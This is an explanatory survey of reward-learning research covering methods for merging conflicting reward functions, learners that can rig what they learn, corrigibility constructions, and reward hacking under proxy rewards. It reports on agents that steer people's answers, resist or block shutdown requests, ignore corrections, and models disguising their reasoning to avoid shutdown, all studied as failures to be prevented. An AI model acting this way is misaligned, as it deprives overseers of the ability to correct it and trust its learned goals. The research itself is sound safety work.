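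Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that language models often share errors when judging which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time on one benchmark, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Such errors undermine the independence assumption behind the mixes and the case for trusting agreement. The figure comes from votes on pairs of answers, not inferred reward weights, so it may not apply to other sources. Errors were much less correlated between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, which suggests that a designer can learn more from sources of different kinds. Even so, the majority vote of the three leading models was more accurate than that of a mixed panel of eleven.

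The learner cannot detect a shared error by looking for disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that if every evaluator responds to the same irrelevant feature, their average score shifts but they still agree. Similarly, if both input reward functions give a feature the same wrong weight, every mix of them does too, and none of the four desiderata requires the learner to doubt that weight. A Gaussian posterior would allow for that doubt, but it would also make the agent hesitate where both inputs are right.

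## Seven ways to combine conflicting rewards, tested against the desiderata

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare seven ways to turn two conflicting reward functions into a posterior. Five, including the Gaussian, mix the weights of the two reward functions. The other two mix the behaviour that the reward functions lead to, then look for rewards that would explain it.

### Mixing the weights

In Alice's case, the reward weights inferred from her choices are u = (3, 0), and those inferred from her words are v = (0, 3). The first weight is for cake and the second for toast.

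| Method | Rewards in the posterior | For Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | u + αv and nothing else | (3, 3), if α = 1 |
| Gaussian | Any weights, centred on the midpoint | A bell curve around (1.5, 1.5) |
| Convex combinations of the inputs | bu + (1 − b)v, for b between 0 and 1 | The line from (3, 0) to (0, 3) |
| Convex combinations of the mixes | Weighted averages of all the feature-by-feature mixes in M | The whole square between (0, 0) and (3, 3) |
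| Uniform points | The mixes in M, all equally likely | The four corners of that square |

The researchers draw b from a beta distribution. With the settings in their experiments, 41 percent of draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the combination is often close to one input. For averages of the mixes, they use a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to more than two proportions.

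The additive method is the simplest, and some evidence supports it. An appendix to *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* compares it with a Bayesian method that centres a Gaussian prior on the designer's reward. The two methods performed very similarly, though the additive method was perhaps slightly more robust. The additive method also works when the two rewards use different features. But it leaves the agent certain that the reward is (3, 3), so the agent has no reason to ask Alice anything.

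Convex combinations of the inputs keep some uncertainty, but they can miss the true reward even when each input has only one wrong weight. Suppose the inputs are (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and the true reward is (0, 0, 1). The true reward is in M, because its first weight matches the first input's and its other weights match the second input's. But every convex combination has the form (1 − b, b, 1). Its first two weights add to 1, so they can't both be zero.

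These combinations also use a single number, b, to set every tradeoff. In the flight example, moving b from 0 to 1 covers every exchange rate between dollars and hours. If the inputs also disagreed about stops, the same b would set the price of both an hour and a stop, so the posterior would leave out someone whose value of time matches the first input and whose dislike of stops matches the second. Averaging all the mixes fills this gap.

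### Mixing the behaviour

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) borrows its main assumption from inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence that its behaviour was good in the training environment. MIRD assumes that each input leads to nearly optimal behaviour for some task, though perhaps not the same task. To draw one reward from the posterior, the program does the following:

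1. Draw a mixing weight b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. For each one, pick u with probability b and v otherwise, and let a noisily rational agent pursue it.
3. Fit a single reward function to the whole set, as if one person had produced every trajectory.

The simulated agent plans by soft value iteration. This works like ordinary planning, except that the value of a state is a smoothed maximum over actions, V(s) = (1/k)·ln Σ exp(k·Q(s,a)), and the agent takes action a with probability exp(k·(Q(s,a) − V(s))). Here k corresponds to β in the choice formula. For example, if k = 1 and a state has two actions with Q-values of 5 and 2, the state's value is 5.05.

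Step 3 uses maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain it as a search for the most random policy that has the same feature expectations as the demonstrations. The program starts with a guess at the weights, finds the policy for them by soft value iteration, and then corrects the weights:

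new weights = old weights + α × (feature expectations of the demonstrations − feature expectations of the policy),

where α is the step size. If the demonstrations contain more cake than the policy produces, the weight on cake goes up. The program repeats this until the two match.

Suppose six of ten simulated café visits end with cake and four with toast. With k = 1, the fitted reward is higher for cake than for toast by ln(6/4), or about 0.4. That is small compared with the input rewards, which had gaps of 3 in opposite directions, so the fitted reward is close to indifferent. Another draw of b might give nine cakes and one toast, and the fitted reward would then clearly favor cake.

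Fitting to behaviour can recover the value of a feature that neither input rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe an agent that must move to one of three states and stay there. The states have features (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0.9, 0.9, 0), and the inputs give those features weights of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The first input leads the agent to the first state, and the second input leads it to the second. If the third feature records whether a smoke alarm still works, the alarm works in both of those states, so a designer testing either input would have had no reason to reward it. Adding or averaging the inputs gives equal weight to the first two features and none to the alarm, so the agent goes to the third state, where the alarm is broken.

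MIRD instead simulates some visits to the first state and some to the second. If the two kinds of visit are equally common, the fitted reward must give the first two features the same weight, w. It must also be higher in both of these states than in the third, which requires an alarm weight above 0.8w. The agent keeps the alarm working because it would do so under either input reward.

### What the theorems guarantee

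Theorem 1 states this generally. For every reward θ in the MIRD posterior, the behaviour of an agent that optimises θ is a convex combination of the two input behaviours:

F(θ) = a·F(u) + (1 − a)·F(v), for some a between 0 and 1.

MIRD satisfies the strong version of informativeness. The simulated trajectories are a blend of the two behaviours, so their feature expectations are a blend too, and the fitted reward reproduces them. If both inputs lead to the same expected total of some feature, every blend has that total as well. MIRD also satisfies behaviour balance when the beta distribution is symmetric, because neither input's behaviour has an advantage.

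The proof treats the simulated trajectories as an exact blend, but with only ten trajectories from noisy agents, this holds only on average. Gleave and Toyer similarly warn that one step in deriving the fitting method from maximum likelihood assumes the demonstrations follow the environment's true probabilities, which a small sample may not do. They consider this a reasonable approximation for large datasets. MIRD makes its own demonstrations, so it can reduce the error by simulating more, though this takes more computing time.

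Theorem 2 follows from Theorem 1. True return is linear in the feature expectations, so a blend of the two behaviours has a true return between theirs. An agent that optimises any reward in the MIRD posterior therefore gets at least as much true return as it would by optimising the worse input reward.

This gives no safety if both inputs are bad. If both lead the household robot to use soap on a pan that soap ruins, every reward in the posterior does too, so the robot ruins the pan and still meets the guarantee. The researchers acknowledge that a robot that tossed a coin to decide which input to follow would have the same guarantee, but they call it the best possible bound for following a reward from a combined posterior. Unlike the coin toss, MIRD also gives the robot a posterior that it can use to ask questions and keep its options open.

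The same argument limits how well the agent can do. Suppose Alice's true weights are −5 per dollar and −5 per hour. The input rewards lead to the $9 and $1 flights, which both return −50, so optimizing any reward in the MIRD posterior also returns −50. The agent therefore can't choose the $2 flight, which would return −35.

The flight example also shows that a reward can reproduce sensible behaviour and still make no sense. Suppose half the simulated bookings are for the $1, nine-hour flight and half for the $9, one-hour flight. These two flights must then have equal reward, so a dollar and an hour must have the same weight, c. Each flight's reward is 10c, while the $2, five-hour flight's is 7c. The simulated agents almost never book that third flight, so c must be positive. With k = 1 and many simulated bookings, the fitted reward gives Alice about 2.3 for every dollar she spends and every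 hour she travels. On this route, an agent maximising that reward still books one of the two input flights. On a new route, it would choose a $12, ten-hour flight over a $3, two-hour one.

So MIRD suits an agent that stays in the environment where it learned. Even there, the theorems cover only an agent that optimises one reward drawn from the posterior. They don't directly cover the option-preserving planner in the experiments, which maximises an average reward minus a penalty.

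### Adding the feature-by-feature mixes

MIRD leaves out most of the mixes because their behaviour is usually not a blend of the two input behaviours. The independent-features variant, MIRD-IF, changes only the second step. For each trajectory, the program chooses among all the members of M rather than just u and v, in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The posterior then includes rewards that reproduce each mix's behaviour. This is the weaker form of support, which is enough for an agent that stays in one environment.

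The table shows how Krasheninnikov and colleagues score the seven methods.

| Method | Informative: strong | Informative: medium | Informative: weak | Support on mixes | Support on tradeoffs | Behaviour balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Combinations of inputs | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Roughly |
| Combinations of mixes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
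| Uniform points | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method that supports the mixes passes even the medium version of informativeness, because two inputs can agree on a route while a mix of their weights leads to a different one, as in the rug example in the last section.

The two simpler methods pass medium informativeness because if one behaviour earns the most under both input rewards, no other behaviour can earn more under a weighted average of them. The same argument applied to all of M shows that combinations of the mixes satisfy the weak version.

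### The cooking tests

The test environment is a small gridworld kitchen where a robot can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or avocado toast. It can't undo any of these steps. The features count the jars of flour, pieces of dough, cakes, toasts and servings of pasta. The robot plans with the adapted attainable utility penalty, which discourages any action that would reduce the return the robot could earn under rewards in the posterior. The discount factor was 0.98, and the penalty weight λ was 1 except in the balance test. Each result comes from five random seeds.

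| Test | First input | Second input | Desired result | Methods that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support on mixes | Cake 3, pasta 1 | Toast 3, pasta 1 | Keep the flour | Additive, combinations of inputs, MIRD |
| Strong informativeness | Cake 3, pasta 1 | Toast 3, pasta 1 | Make dough | Gaussian, combinations of mixes, uniform points, MIRD-IF |
| Weak informativeness | Cake about 0.1 | Cake 1 | Make a cake | Gaussian |
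| Behaviour balance | Cake, from 0.01 to 0.7 | Toast 1 | Make dough, then stop | Additive always; the others in some settings |

The first two tests use identical inputs but require opposite behaviour. One input leads to cake and the other to toast, and both need dough. Under the strong version of informativeness, the robot should make the dough, because neither input leads to pasta. But M also contains a reward that gives 1 for pasta and nothing for cake or toast, and the robot can only keep that option open by saving the flour.

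Averaging the input rewards never leads to pasta. With b = 0.5, cake and toast are worth 1.5 each, still more than pasta's 1, and any other b makes one of them worth more. MIRD's simulated agents set out to make cake or toast, so its fitted rewards don't lead to pasta either, and both methods lead to making dough.

The right choice depends on how the inputs went wrong. Suppose that for each food exactly one input has the right weight, that each input is equally likely to be right, and that the errors are independent. Then there is a 25 percent chance that Alice cares only about pasta, which is a good reason to save the flour. If instead one input is right about everything, the chance is zero and saving the flour only delays her meal. A designer can't tell from the two reward functions which case applies, and has to know something about the sources, such as whether a single misunderstanding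 would make all of one source's weights wrong or whether mistakes affect one weight at a time.

The appendix gives two accounts of the additive method in this kitchen. In one, the robot goes on to make cake or toast, while in the other it makes dough. The first account fits the method better because a robot with only one candidate reward has no options to preserve.

In the third test, a program inferred the first input from the state of the kitchen. The kitchen already contained a cake, which a person had probably made, so the program gave cakes a weight of about 0.1. Both inputs therefore favoured making another cake, and six of the seven methods made one. The Gaussian method did not. Its posterior for the cake weight had a mean of about 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, which implied a 22 percent chance that Alice dislikes cake. This failure depends on an arbitrary choice of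 scale. Multiplying both inputs by ten would not change the behaviour either one favours, but with the same standard deviation it would make a negative cake weight almost impossible.

### When one input is much larger

In the balance test, the cake weight varied while the toast weight stayed at 1, and λ ranged from 0.01 to 5. The danger is that the larger reward overwhelms the smaller one and the robot makes toast without asking. This happened every time with the additive method and least often with MIRD and MIRD-IF.

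Averages of the inputs are sensitive to scale because they favor cake only when b times the cake weight exceeds 1 − b. That happens in about 20 percent of draws with a cake weight of 0.1, and in about 6 percent with a weight of 0.01. MIRD simulates an agent acting on each input, so a small cake weight still produces cakes, as long as the simulated agent is rational enough to act on a small difference.

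MIRD-IF was less robust here than MIRD because its mixes are unbalanced. If the cake weight is x, the four pairs of weights for toast and cake are (0, 0), (0, x), (1, 0) and (1, x). Only the second leads to cake, while the last two lead to toast. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this a slight imbalance, but twice as many pairs lead to toast as to cake, so the table's full marks for MIRD-IF and uniform points seem generous.

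Uniform points has a further problem that behaviour balance doesn't capture. Behaviour balance counts how often each behaviour appears in the posterior, but the robot's penalty measures how much return it would lose. A cake weight of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the penalty, however often the robot draws it. A designer who cares about preserving options therefore needs to balance the losses as well as the frequencies.

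MIRD and MIRD-IF had their own fault, in that the robot sometimes did nothing. If all ten simulated trajectories end in toast, they show that toast is better than cake, but not whether cake is good or bad. The fitting method may then give toast a positive weight, and cake and dough negative ones. A prior centred on zero doesn't prevent this, because in a choice between two foods it favours giving one a positive weight and the other an equally large negative one. Once some rewards in the posterior penalise dough, the cautious robot may avoid making it.

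The paper's plots for this test show only the most common outcome over five seeds, so they indicate which methods fail more easily but don't give reliable failure rates. The researchers recommend MIRD for most uses and MIRD-IF where robustness matters more. If the only aim is to preserve options, they think the uniform points method also works well, and it is far simpler.

### Scaling up, and what came later

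These results assume linear rewards, exactly two inputs, known transition probabilities and few enough states to list. The researchers ran no experiments with active learning, which leaves half the case for the desiderata untested. They therefore did not test support on intermediate tradeoffs, which mainly helps an agent choose questions.

Computing time is the most obvious obstacle to larger problems. Every correction to the weights in step 3 requires solving a planning problem, and the whole fit yields one sample. If a fit takes 200 corrections, a posterior of 1,000 samples takes 200,000 planning problems. For MIRD-IF, each additional weight on which the inputs differ also doubles the number of mixes. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say a deep-learning method could replace the fitting step, but expect that running it once per sample could take too much computation to be practical. They suggest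 representing the posterior with a Bayesian neural network, which holds a distribution over its own parameters.

Baur and colleagues used a similar approach in their method for learning from four kinds of feedback. On small grids, it trained a reward model in less than 5 seconds, while a standard sampling method that solves a planning problem at each step took about 155 seconds. This speedup doesn't carry over to MIRD's purpose, because their method multiplies likelihoods, which is the step that goes wrong when two confident sources conflict.

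The later paper *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) addresses part of the problem. It uses neural networks to learn a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations, then keeps a posterior over how much weight each reward should get. This closely resembles convex combinations of the inputs, with active learning added. A person picks the better of two trajectories, and the program selects the pair expected to rule out the most candidate weightings. It also divides each learned reward by the return that its own expert policy earns, which reduces the problem of unequal scales.

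In one simulation, an agent had to divide its time between fighting a fire and escorting six lost people to safety. After 10 answers from a simulated person, it consistently saved everyone, but it needed 25 to closely match the person's preferred balance. This suggests that asking questions can quickly resolve a conflict between two rewards when the true reward is a weighted sum of them. If the learned rewards were (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) and the true reward was (0, 0, 1), no number of answers would be enough to find it, because no weighted sum of the learned rewards equals it.

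In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) criticise the 2021 approach for needing a lot of computation and being limited to linear rewards in small, fully listed environments. Their method, LEOPARD, turns every kind of feedback into rankings of trajectories that the program has observed, so it can train a neural network without considering every possible trajectory. It ranks good demonstrations above the agent's own attempts and failed demonstrations below them. They compared LEOPARD with two other ways of combining demonstrations and preferences, but not with MIRD. LEOPARD also fits one reward function to all the feedback, so it doesn't produce the broad posterior that the desiderata require when sources conflict.

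*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the 2021 paper as a study of strategies for conflicting rewards, and links this problem to learning from labellers whose preferences differ. No published study appears to have run MIRD or MIRD-IF outside the cooking world, or tested either with an agent that asks questions.

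## Learners that can influence what they learn

In the café, the robot waits at the counter until Alice says whether she wants cake or toast. If cake is easier to carry, the robot can expect more reward when she says "cake", and it might get that answer by asking, "You'd like the cake, wouldn't you?" A learner that influences what it learns in this way can end up learning whichever reward is easiest to satisfy.

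Armstrong and colleagues worked out when a learner can influence what it learns. Their theory covers any rule that turns experience into beliefs about reward, including rules that most people wouldn't call learning.

### Riggable and influenceable processes

An agent takes a fixed number of actions and receives an observation after each one. The full record is its history, h. A reward-learning process, ρ, gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h, ρ) once the history is complete. If R(h) is the return of history h under R, the agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

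V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h),

where the outer sum runs over histories and the inner one over reward functions. The history matters twice here. It determines what the agent achieved, and it also determines which reward function scores the achievement. An agent can therefore raise V by changing the scoring.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker reward is easier to earn, so the child will get 10 if that reward turns out to be the right one and 1 if the doctor reward does. The child may be able to gain by choosing which parent to ask, depending on what the parents are likely to say.

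| What the child believes | Reward learned from the mother | Reward learned from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
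| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

A process is unriggable if no policy can shift the reward that the agent expects to learn. Let e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ)·R, which is the average reward function after history h. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π, from any point in the history onwards. The agent can still ask questions. An answer may make the child certain of one reward, as long as the choice of question doesn't change the average over possible answers.

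A process is uninfluenceable if the agent learns its reward only by learning fixed facts about its environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives the probability of each reward in each possible environment μ, so that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h), summed over environments.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. When an agent updates by Bayes' rule, its expected posterior probability for each environment equals its prior probability, whatever policy it follows. Averaging the formula over histories therefore gives Σ P(R | η, μ)·P(μ), which does not depend on the policy.

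The reverse does not hold, as the child with independent parents shows. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child that asks the mother becomes certain of the banker reward, so that must be the right reward in this world. If the child asks the father instead, it becomes certain of the doctor reward, so that must be the right reward in the same world, and no rule η can satisfy both requirements.

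### Reversing a reward

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, there is a one-half chance that the agent will be rewarded for a white win and a one-half chance that it will be rewarded for a black win. The process is therefore unriggable, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

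Rohin Shah gives a more everyday example in the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of alignment research. A student could manipulate her teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects. The overall mix of deadlines stays the same, so the process is unriggable. Shah suspects it may also count as uninfluenceable, depending on the exact definitions.

A theorem in the 2020 paper supports that suspicion. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one that has the same average reward after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. The chess agent thus has an uninfluenceable counterpart that also swaps its rewards and loses on purpose.

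The construction may need strange environments, such as ones where the coin lands differently depending on whether the agent made the swap. It may also need strange rewards. In the example of the child with independent parents, let B be the banker reward and D the doctor reward. The construction makes 1.5B − 0.5D the right reward when both parents would say banker, and 0.5B + 0.5D when they would disagree. After the mother says banker, these two cases are equally likely, so the rewards average to B. A designer who wants an uninfluenceable process to provide protection therefore has to check that the process's environments and rewards make sense.

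### Losing under every candidate reward

Riggable learning processes can lead an agent to act against every reward it might learn. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother incurs a penalty of 1 under either reward.

| Choice | Return under banker reward | Return under doctor reward | Reward the child learns | Return the child receives |
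|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both rewards, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. In their definition, every possible outcome of the rejected policy must score higher than every possible outcome of the chosen one, under every reward the process could produce.

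They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. They also prove that any riggable process can be relabelled so that its best policy does. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another while preserving mixtures, so that an even mixture of two rewards becomes an even mixture of their replacements. Charging 1 for asking the mother is a relabelling. Without the charge, the child still picks the parent with the easier answer, but loses nothing under either reward. So when a designer sees no harm from a riggable process, that may be only because of the particular rewards involved.

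### Learning what people would have said

If you tell an agent to maximise the reward you wrote in an envelope an hour ago, it cannot change what you wrote. If you tell it to maximise whatever reward the envelope contains in an hour, it can write its own. But if you tell it to maximise the reward you would have written had you never switched it on, writing a note no longer helps, because that note is not evidence of what you would have written.

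This idea can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a fixed default policy, d, and the agent's reward becomes whatever the original process would have produced if the agent had followed d:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | d, μ) · P(R | h, ρ), summed over histories.

The agent remains free to act differently from d, but its actions no longer affect which reward is right.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method in a grid four cells wide and three high. A robot starts in the second cell of the middle row. The father is one cell to the west and the mother two cells to the east. Money, worth 10 under the banker reward, is directly north of the starting cell, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under the doctor reward, is directly south. Each move gives a reward of -0.1 under both. The episode ends when the robot reaches either object or walks into a wall.

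The first parent the ordinary robot visits determines its reward. Until then, the robot gives each reward a probability of one half. The counterfactual robot's default policy is to move east three times, which would take it to the mother and then into the wall, so its reward is whatever the mother would say. The researchers also treat her answer as correct when they score both robots.

| What the robot expects | Ordinary robot | Return by its own reckoning | Correct return | Counterfactual robot | Correct return |
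|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |
| Parents agree, answer unknown | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 |

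When the mother is sure to say banker, the ordinary robot already knows her answer, but the banker reward doesn't count in full until the robot hears it from her, so it makes five moves instead of one. When both parents are sure to say doctor, the robot avoids them because it can count half of the money's reward of 10 while it stays uncertain, but would get at most 1 after a visit.

When the parents' answers are independent, the robot asks the father only because he is closer. The parents disagree half the time, and when they do, the robot picks the wrong object and gets a return of −0.3.

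These failures come from the robot's objective, so better training would not remove them. The researchers trained each robot 1,000 times with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action. This training made the ordinary robots better at the wrong behaviour.

The counterfactual robot's advantage depends partly on the default policy. If the default had been to visit the father, and his answer had counted as correct, both robots would have had a return of 5.2 when the parents' answers were independent. If the default had been to walk straight to the money, the counterfactual robot would have kept giving the rewards equal probability and taken the money even when both parents would have said "doctor". The designer therefore has to choose a default that gathers good information.

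The robot must also predict what would have happened under the default. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent can learn to predict this if people respond in the same stable way in the actual and the hypothetical case. They also warn that an agent with uninfluenceable learning still has an incentive to gather information, which could lead it to interrogate someone by force.

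### Leaving room for correction

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. People decide whether to intervene partly from what they see the agent do, so the agent's behaviour affects the reward it ends up with. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The researchers suggest looking for a compromise that is almost unriggable but easier to modify.

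Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that designers want to stay able to correct an agent because they may have specified the goal badly, the agent may have learned it badly, or people may change their minds. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), later correction often lets an agent limit its worst-case regret, though the agent may act to avoid being corrected.

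Counterfactual learning handles real corrections poorly. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may ignore an update that people would not have made under the default policy. Suppose the mother would have said "banker", but is appalled by how the robot gets the money and tells it to stop. The robot carries on because she would not have objected under the default policy, where it just walks over to her.

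In response to the 2020 paper, Shah argues that designers should not train an agent against a fixed rule for updating its beliefs. He imagines a robot that infers what Alice likes from what she eats. It finds apples easier to grasp than bananas, so it learns to exploit the rule by throwing the bananas away, watching her eat an apple and concluding that she likes apples. Shah prefers assistance games, in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows at first. The assistant maximises expected reward under its prior over what the person wants, so it gains by collecting informative evidence and has no incentive to distort what it learns. *AssistanceZero* (2025) also says that assistance games remove incentives for deception.

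Shah acknowledges that this fails if the prior or the update rule inside the game is wrong. Everitt and colleagues add that the designer must supply the link between the true reward and people's behaviour, since data alone cannot reveal it. Sharing a reward with a person also doesn't determine how openly an assistant should behave. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies the trade-offs an assistant faces when it could interfere with what the person sees.

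Another approach leaves the process riggable and changes what the agent maximises. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plans at every step as if its current reward function would last for ever. The agent gains nothing by causing or preventing an update, so people can correct it freely, provided that its reward function has no other effect on the world and scores only the state of the world.

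But such an agent has no reason to seek correction. In the parent grid, it would start with an even mixture of the two rewards and go straight to the money, whatever the parents would have said. Everitt and colleagues propose combining the two approaches, so that the agent learns its reward in an uninfluenceable way but ignores the possibility that people will change the learning process itself. If that process causes trouble, people can replace it, and the agent has no incentive to resist.

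Hudson proposes a construction that preserves long-term planning. An agent is heading for a target and must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down. It can first make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose the target is worth 10, the detour costs 2, and half of all direct trips trigger a request. Hudson lets the agent refuse requests at no cost, then rewards each action with the return it would have brought if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are:

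| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 8 | 8.1 |

The agent now goes directly to the target and accepts any request. It considers only the immediate reward, but that reward already includes a prediction of the long-term return. Hudson proves that, under stated conditions, the transformation doesn't reduce the agent's performance on the original goal before a request arrives. In gridworld experiments, agents trained on the transformed goal accepted updates, which agents given standard training resisted. In a test, a prompt based on the same idea greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown.

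The construction does not penalise the agent for blocking updates in ways that lose it no reward. The designer therefore has to make every form of interference reduce the agent's reward at least slightly. The agent also gets no reward for helping people discover that its goal is wrong, unless the original goal already includes giving such help.

All these methods become harder to apply when the agent can change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would hate the life once he had it. One objective the paper considers resembles counterfactual learning, because it scores each moment by the preferences Derek would have had without the assistant. Without the assistant, he would keep dreaming of being a poet, so the assistant pushes him into becoming one and keeps him there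 even though he is miserable.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each could either encourage undesirable influence or make the assistant too cautious to be useful. The most cautious requires the assistant to do at least as well as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. In their example of an assistant that could turn someone into a conspiracy theorist, the only policy that meets this requirement is to do nothing, even if the person already is one.

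## Guarantees when optimising a proxy that correlates with the true reward

Once reward learning ends, someone has to optimise the learned reward. That reward is still a proxy, so the designer wants to know when a policy that scores higher on it will also score higher on the true reward.

### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) sets the strictest standard, which is that no change of policy may raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if it meets this standard and hackable otherwise. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same return when one of them has a higher true return.

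Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns a separate reward for each.

| True reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Hackable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | No set of rooms has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than another |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The attic alone beats the bedroom and kitchen together on the proxy |
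| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | Any two rooms are worth more than any one |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The attic and bedroom beat the kitchen on the proxy, but are worth 2.5 against 3 |

Even the unhackable pairs become hackable once the robot can choose its actions at random. In the first row, cleaning the attic with probability one half has a proxy return of 0.5 and a true return of 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen for certain has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Switching from the kitchen to the random policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

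Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all stochastic policies only if it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, and an equivalent one ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

The proof is short for agents that can choose a policy at random at the start and then keep to it. It uses mixtures of two policies, one that is best under both rewards and one that is worst under both. Suppose a third policy has the same proxy return as a mixture that plays the best policy 40 percent of the time, and the same true return as a mixture that plays it 60 percent of the time. The 50 percent mixture then has a higher proxy return than the third policy but a lower true return, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is therefore unhackable only if the two percentages match for every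 policy, which means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

The same result holds for an agent that chooses its actions from the present state alone, though it needs a different proof because such an agent cannot make one random choice and stick to it. The result also holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. With a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided the policies don't all behave alike. Such a proxy exists because a reward that changes gradually until it reverses a preference between two policies must pass through a point where they tie.

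The standard is probably too strict to be useful as a test. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only disagreement involves behaviour that no training run would find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to wash dishes. Its reward ranks solving climate change too low, but the agent would not learn to do that anyway. They still think learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting and checking it before deployment.

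### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

A designer usually picks a proxy because it tracks her aim in the behaviour she has in mind. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) formalise this in *Correlated Proxies* using a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits, weighted by the policy's occupancy measure.

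Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes in this sense, because when people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter journeys. The proxy and the true reward can still disagree by any amount in situations that normal driving never produces, such as the car that never left the ramp in the highway merge example.

The reference policy also sets the threshold for reward hacking, which on their definition occurs when a policy optimised for an r-correlated proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. A mediocre policy does not count if it still has a higher true return than the reference policy. Optimising an absurd objective, such as the negative of the true reward, does not count either, because such an objective is not a correlated proxy.

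From r alone, they derive a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true return. Put both rewards on a common scale by subtracting their averages under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations. Let E be the new policy's proxy return on this scale and G its true return, so that the reference policy has 0 for both. Then

G ≥ (E − √((1 − r²)·χ²)) / r.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures,

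χ² = Σ (μ_new − μ_ref)² / μ_ref, summed over states and actions.

The bound follows from expressing the scaled proxy as r times the scaled true reward plus an error. Under the reference policy, the error averages zero and has variance 1 − r². A new policy can raise the average error by spending more time where the error is large, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rise to √((1 − r²)·χ²). Any proxy gain beyond this limit must come from the true reward.

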